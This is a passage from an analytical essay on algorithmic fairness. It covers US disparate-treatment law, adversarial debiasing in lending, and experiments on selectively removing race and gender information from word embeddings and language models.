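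Lohaus and colleagues conclude that some methods for achieving demographic parity are probably unlawful in many American settings. When nobody admits to intentional discrimination, courts let plaintiffs prove it with evidence that an employer systematically treated one group better than similar people from another. They argue that two people with the same score f are similar in the relevant sense, yet a debiased network may accept one and reject the other because of the sex it infers from their photographs. It shouldn't matter to a court whether the network received a person's sex from a form or inferred it.

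The argument is weakest where it calls people with the same score "similar". If f comes from records that underrate women, a woman and a man with the same score aren't equally good, and raising her score may correct an error. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence only when the outcome isn't a direct measure of performance and the bias is well established. An employer would therefore need the kind of outside evidence of label bias described in the previous section.

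Legal scholars disagree about which debiasing methods the law allows. Joshua Kroll and colleagues consider it safest to build fairness into a model's design, before it scores anyone, rather than to adjust scores afterwards. Jason Bent argues that combining racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently, even if the data are used only in training. Deborah Hellman thinks that even using a protected attribute when making decisions is sometimes acceptable, because disparate treatment depends on intent.

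Much of the disagreement stems from the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because using them would have promoted no black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Some scholars infer that correcting an algorithm's results after the fact may be illegal. Xiang and Raji report a narrower reading, in which the decisive fact was that the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the test. Under that reading, applicants whom a model has not yet scored have no such claim.

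The legal risk also depends on the fairness criterion. Lohaus and colleagues found the clearest signs of treatment by group where the original gap was large and the penalty for demographic parity was strong. They think criteria that match error rates across groups need not involve disparate treatment, because making a test equally reliable for everyone is a more accepted use of racial data. Their reasoning favours equalized odds over demographic parity, but equalized odds doesn't guarantee that a model avoids disparate treatment, since a predictor can also equalise error rates by applying different standards to each group.

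### Debiasing as a search for alternatives

Lenders already use adversarial debiasing. Zest AI, an American company that builds credit models for banks and credit unions, has described training a model against an adversary that tries to guess applicants' race or sex from the model's scores. It offers lenders alternative models that differ in accuracy and equality. This description comes from the seller, so it shows that the method is in use but is weak evidence that borrowers benefit.

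Such a search fits the last step of a disparate-impact case. If a debiased model predicts default almost as well as the original and approves more people from the disadvantaged group, the original model's disparity is harder to defend as necessary. The lender can then choose the better model before scoring any applicants. The lender doesn't have to aim for equal approval rates, and it can reject the debiased model if, for example, probes show that the model treats people according to their group.

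Two of the organisations suing the CFPB, the consulting firm BLDS and the software company SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination. National Mortgage News, in *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, reports that both expect to lose business under the new rule. Lenders are less likely to pay for this testing if they have no legal reason to look for unintended disparities.

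### Who decides that a factor is legitimate

The developer or the organisation that commissions the model usually makes the first decision about which influences of the protected attribute are legitimate. In research, this decision may be a single line in the description of an experiment, as when Xu and colleagues treated occupation as legitimate for predicting income. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, report that researchers sometimes justify such choices by citing court cases, sometimes by relying on people's intuitions about fairness, and less often by referring to political philosophy. Legitimacy depends on the task, so a court's acceptance of a choice for one job may not justify the same choice for a loan.

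Fazelpour and Lipton also criticise fairness measures for leaving out how a disparity arose and who is responsible for correcting it. If poor schools cause a difference in test scores, an employer, a university and a government may have different duties to the people affected. The employer could then legitimately use the test score because it needs the skill now, while the university could have less justification for doing so because it can teach the skill.

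Predictive accuracy is the most common justification for using a factor. A business-necessity defence based on prediction requires it, but it isn't sufficient. Sex predicted insurance risk accurately, but European insurers lost the right to use it. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who Should Be Generated?* that accurate statistics on who holds a job don't establish that the people language models invent in stories should match them.

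Even if everyone agrees that a model may use a factor, they must still decide how much disparity the factor may produce. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a company that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model given only the applicant's sex predicts these two probabilities correctly. If the company then hires everyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%, it hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

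The company in this example uses sex directly, which would be unlawful, but a threshold can magnify the effect of a permitted factor in the same way. Plecko and Bareinboim treat business necessity as a choice of which causal pathways are allowed to carry a difference between groups. They argue that automated decisions need more guidance from regulators, because approving a factor doesn't settle whether a company may use it in a way that enlarges the existing difference.

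Legislators and regulators settle some cases in advance, as with age in American credit scores or engine size in European car insurance. Courts decide others, but only after someone notices a disparity and has the legal right to challenge it. An American mortgage lender may still have to justify its factors under the Fair Housing Act. A credit card issuer in a state without its own disparate-impact rule now largely decides for itself whether its factors are justified, unless a rejected applicant can show that the issuer meant to discriminate.

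## Whether harmful use of group information can be separated from useful knowledge in language models

A language model, which is trained to predict text, should treat Maria as usually a woman's name without inferring from it that Maria is a nurse rather than a doctor. People may use the same model to translate letters, answer legal questions and screen job applications, so the same information about a group can be necessary for one task and harmful in another. Text is a good test of selective removal because researchers can ask a model about names, occupations and facts separately.

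### The word-analogy experiment

Zhang and colleagues tried their adversary on word embeddings as well as census data. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. This makes it possible to complete analogies by arithmetic. For "man is to woman as he is to ...", a program calculates

v = woman − man + he

and looks for the word closest to v, which should be "she". The same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes. For "he is to she as doctor is to ...", the closest words in embeddings trained on Wikipedia were "nurse", "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid".

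To define gender, Zhang and colleagues took ten pairs of male and female words, calculated the difference within each pair, and found the main direction that these differences share, g. The adversary received the predictor's answer to an analogy and tried to predict how far the correct answer lay along g. The predictor could alter v only by removing a single direction w, which it learned during training:

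ŷ = v − w(w·v).

This aims at full removal, since the adversary penalises any trace of gender in the answer, including the gender of "she".

After debiasing, "nurse" was still the first completion for "doctor", but "obstetrician", "pediatrician", "dentist" and "surgeon" came next. Zhang and colleagues explain that "nurse" stayed first because it is the nearest neighbour of "doctor" in these embeddings. The debiased embeddings still completed the analogy "man is to woman as he is to" with "she".

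The useful analogy may have survived because the removal was incomplete. The overlap between w and g was 0.55, where 1 would mean the predictor removed exactly the gender direction. A difference that points along g therefore keeps 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, of its length in that direction, which may be enough to get from "he" to "she". Zhang and colleagues report completions for only one stereotyped analogy and no overall accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish how much useful knowledge the predictor lost.

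A word can also keep its gendered neighbours after losing its gender along g. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) reports that Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found this with an earlier method that removes g by calculation. Software could still sort the 1,000 most gendered words into male and female groups with 92.5% accuracy. In Kenna's own smaller test, accuracy was 88.9% after the earlier method and 66% after adversarial training, compared with 50% by chance. But Kenna trained the embeddings on one short book with 1,312 distinct words, gave the adversarial version twice as much training, and didn't check whether the embeddings were still useful.

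### Switching off features inside a model

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested more directly whether stereotypes can be separated from useful knowledge. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, lists of eight words and asked it to label each word with a race or gender. Some lists contained first names from a set of 400 whose usual race and gender were known. Others contained occupations such as engineer or janitor, for which no label is correct.

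For occupations, they measured bias by how far the model's labels were from equal shares:

KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c)),

where P(c) is the share of answers with label c and R(c) is an equal share. The measure is 0 if an occupation gets every label equally often. For four races its maximum is 2 (the published figures imply logarithms to base 2), which means that an occupation always gets the same race.

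They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 100 features per layer, choosing either correlated features, whose activity goes together with a particular race or gender, or influential features, which have the largest estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer. Finally, they set the selected features to zero and repeated the questions. The table gives the main results for race.

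| Features removed | Task used to find them | Names labelled correctly | Bias in occupations | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9% | 0.910 | – |
| Correlated | Names | 95.2% | 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Influential | Names | 92.9% | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Correlated and influential | Names | 95.1% | 1.784 | +96.0% |
| Correlated | Occupations | 81.1% | 1.011 | +11.1% |
| Influential but not correlated | Occupations | 94.5% | 0.653 | −28.2% |

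Removing the features that correlated with race in the names task barely changed name recognition, which rose from 94.9% to 95.2%, or about five answers out of 1,600. But it made the occupation labels more stereotyped. Removing the features that were both correlated and influential nearly doubled the bias. The largest reduction in bias, 34.2%, came with a drop of two percentage points in accuracy on names. The result in the last row is arguably a better compromise, with most of that reduction and a loss of only 0.4 points.

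The result for correlated features is only an indirect warning about adversarial debiasing, in which an adversary that receives a model's representation pushes the model to remove whatever reveals race. After the removal, the model still identified the race of 95% of the names, so the result can't show what fully removing race would do. It does show that a feature's correlation with race is a poor guide to whether the feature produces stereotypes. The most influential features responded to things like dates, technical terms and programming code. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model links formal language with competence, and competence with race, but this interpretation rests on a handful of features.

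The best method also depended on the attribute. For gender, removing influential features found in the names task reduced bias by 6.1% and raised name recognition from 87.3% to 88.0%. Removing those found in the occupation task reduced bias by only 3.5% and raised the output's perplexity (how improbable the text is under another language model) by 70.5%. When the model had to say what education each occupation requires, removing correlated features brought its answers 30.7% closer to American labour statistics. Removing influential features moved them 75.5% further away, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost every occupation.

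The favourable results for race depended on the wording of the prompt. When Shan and Mueller asked the model to write the label before the word instead of after it, every removal for race lowered accuracy on names and increased bias. Each occupation also appeared only eight times, so the measured shares are rough estimates.

The gender results have some support from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the occupation's stereotype. Removing influential features raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, and overall accuracy from 78.5% to 81.4%. But all four ways of choosing which features to remove helped about equally, including one that had slightly increased gender bias in the occupation labels, so the occupation test doesn't reliably predict how a removal will affect other tasks.

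### Erasing whatever a user profile reveals

Developers often don't know users' protected attributes, but may have text that hints at them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used users' "About me" texts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The task was to predict whether other users would rate an answer as helpful.

A language model first turns each answer into a representation x and its author's profile into a representation h. The method calculates how x and h vary together across all the examples,

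Ω = (1/n) Σ x hᵀ,

and finds the 50 directions in x that are most strongly connected with the profiles. It removes them by linear projection, and a new classifier then predicts helpfulness from what is left. Shao and colleagues compared this with a similar method that uses the actual group labels. The gap in the table is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates, in percentage points. Each cell gives the figures for no removal, removal with labels and removal with profiles, averaged over three language models.

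| Attribute and site | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5, 3.4, 2.0 | 67.4%, 66.8%, 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7, 7.1, 4.2 | 61.0%, 60.9%, 57.1% |
| Country, English | 10.1, 9.8, 9.4 | 59.3%, 59.5%, 57.8% |
| Reputation, Stack Overflow | 8.6, 0.2, 0.3 | 69.2%, 68.4%, 67.5% |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 | 56.7%, 56.1%, 54.3% |

Profiles often worked as well as labels or better, probably because they contain more detail than a single label. Removing 50 random directions changed little, so the choice of directions mattered. The losses of accuracy are larger than they look, because half of the answers count as helpful, so guessing is right 50% of the time. On the Mathematics site, the classifier lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. On Stack Overflow, removal widened the gap between the true positive rates for men and women, which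 had been almost equal.

This method is less selective than removal with labels, because it removes everything in an answer that is associated with the author's profile. One user of the English site mentions having a degree in linguistics and being a native speaker of American English. Both facts help explain why this person's answers about American usage might be good, and the second also suggests a country. The method cannot keep the expertise and remove only the nationality.

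### Questions where the right answer depends on the group

A model that treats all groups alike will sometimes be wrong. American law has required men but not women to register for the military draft, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. They found that 32 of 37 existing fairness tests for language models reward a model for ignoring group differences.

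Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In half of the questions the groups should be distinguished, and in the other half they should be treated alike. Four sets concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as whether a stereotype about one group is more harmful than the same statement about another. Let A be the number of questions on which a model correctly distinguishes the groups, and W the number on which it distinguishes them when it should not. The two scores are

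difference awareness = A / (number of questions where the groups differ),

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on the first measure, while one that always distinguishes them may do well on the first but not on the second.

Two models that were nearly perfect on older fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models debiasing instructions, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was larger on questions of value, but models also abandoned correct facts. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum, perhaps because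 the instructions made models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. When models were instructed to pay more attention to differences, they also distinguished between groups that they should have treated alike.

Standard tests of general ability can miss this kind of damage. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) reports that debiasing training for a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually filling in blanks, caused no significant loss of general knowledge or instruction-following ability. Neither result measures whether the model can still identify when a group difference matters.

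Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) that newer models have the same difficulty. They tested ten models on the four sets about values, using instructions to reconsider the answer. They also tried a two-step method in which the model first judges whether group membership is relevant and then answers. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, did on questions about whether an occupation should try to recruit more people from a particular group. The third column can be calculated from the other two.

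| | Correct where groups should be distinguished | Correct where they should be treated alike | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76.8% | 44.0% | 60.4% |
| Asked to reconsider | 24.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| Two steps | 89.7% | 14.0% | 51.9% |
| Two steps, with the relevant principle supplied | 91.6% | 80.2% | 85.9% |

The second row averages three prompts, one of which only repeats the question, and the paper's tables seem inconsistent about which results belong to that prompt. The overall pattern is still clear, since the model almost always treated groups alike when asked to reconsider and distinguished them under the two-step method. Neither approach helped it tell the two kinds of question apart, and it did well only when the researchers told it which kind each question was.

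Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that models have difference awareness but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. The last row supports the claim about difference awareness, because the model could usually apply the right principle once it had it. However, "correct" here means agreement with the benchmark, in which extra recruitment is the right answer for well-paid occupations where a minority is underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark many of these answers differently. The reversals of factual answers in the earlier study are stronger evidence that debiasing can do harm.

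Training can teach models some of the distinction that instructions don't. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to judge whether a question requires recognising a group difference. Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%, with almost all the improvement on questions where groups should be treated alike, which the original model got right only 11.3% of the time. The first round of training also made some explanations more harmful. For example, the model correctly judged that a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics as religious educators, but justified this by claiming that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". A second round of training on safer explanations reduced such cases by 72.6%.

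The trained model reached 97% accuracy on the sets about values, but this probably overstates what it learned, because some sets contain fewer than 70 distinct scenarios in many different wordings, and Wang and colleagues intended them for testing, not training. Pan and colleagues also tried 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education. The share of appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, which is better evidence that the training carried over to new questions.

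### From test questions to decisions about people

These results favour removing group information selectively from general-purpose language models. Group membership is essential to some of the questions these models have to answer and should be irrelevant to others, so removing it everywhere would cause errors. But someone still has to specify which questions belong in each category. Pan and colleagues needed thousands of labelled examples, and researchers had to give GPT-5.6 Luna the principle. The same problem arises in choosing legitimate factors for a loan or hiring decision, but with a general-purpose model it arises for every question a user might ask.

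Selective removal also does little to stop later users from misusing group information. After the removal that reduced racial bias most, Gemma still identified the race of 93% of names, so an employer could ask it for applicants' race. A company that builds a model only to rank job applications doesn't need it to recognise names, so it can delete names from the applications or remove more of the group information from the model.

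None of these experiments shows how a debiased model would treat applicants, borrowers or patients. A model that labels the word "engineer" with different races more evenly may still rate identical applications from black and white engineers differently. Wang and colleagues caution that their multiple-choice questions may not predict, for example, how a model writes a recommendation letter. The Stack Exchange study comes closest because it compares error rates for the work of real people, but it measures helpfulness by other users' votes, which may already favour well-known members.

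An employer that wanted to use a debiased language model would therefore have to test it on job applications, for instance with identical résumés under different names, like those Bertrand and Mullainathan sent to employers.
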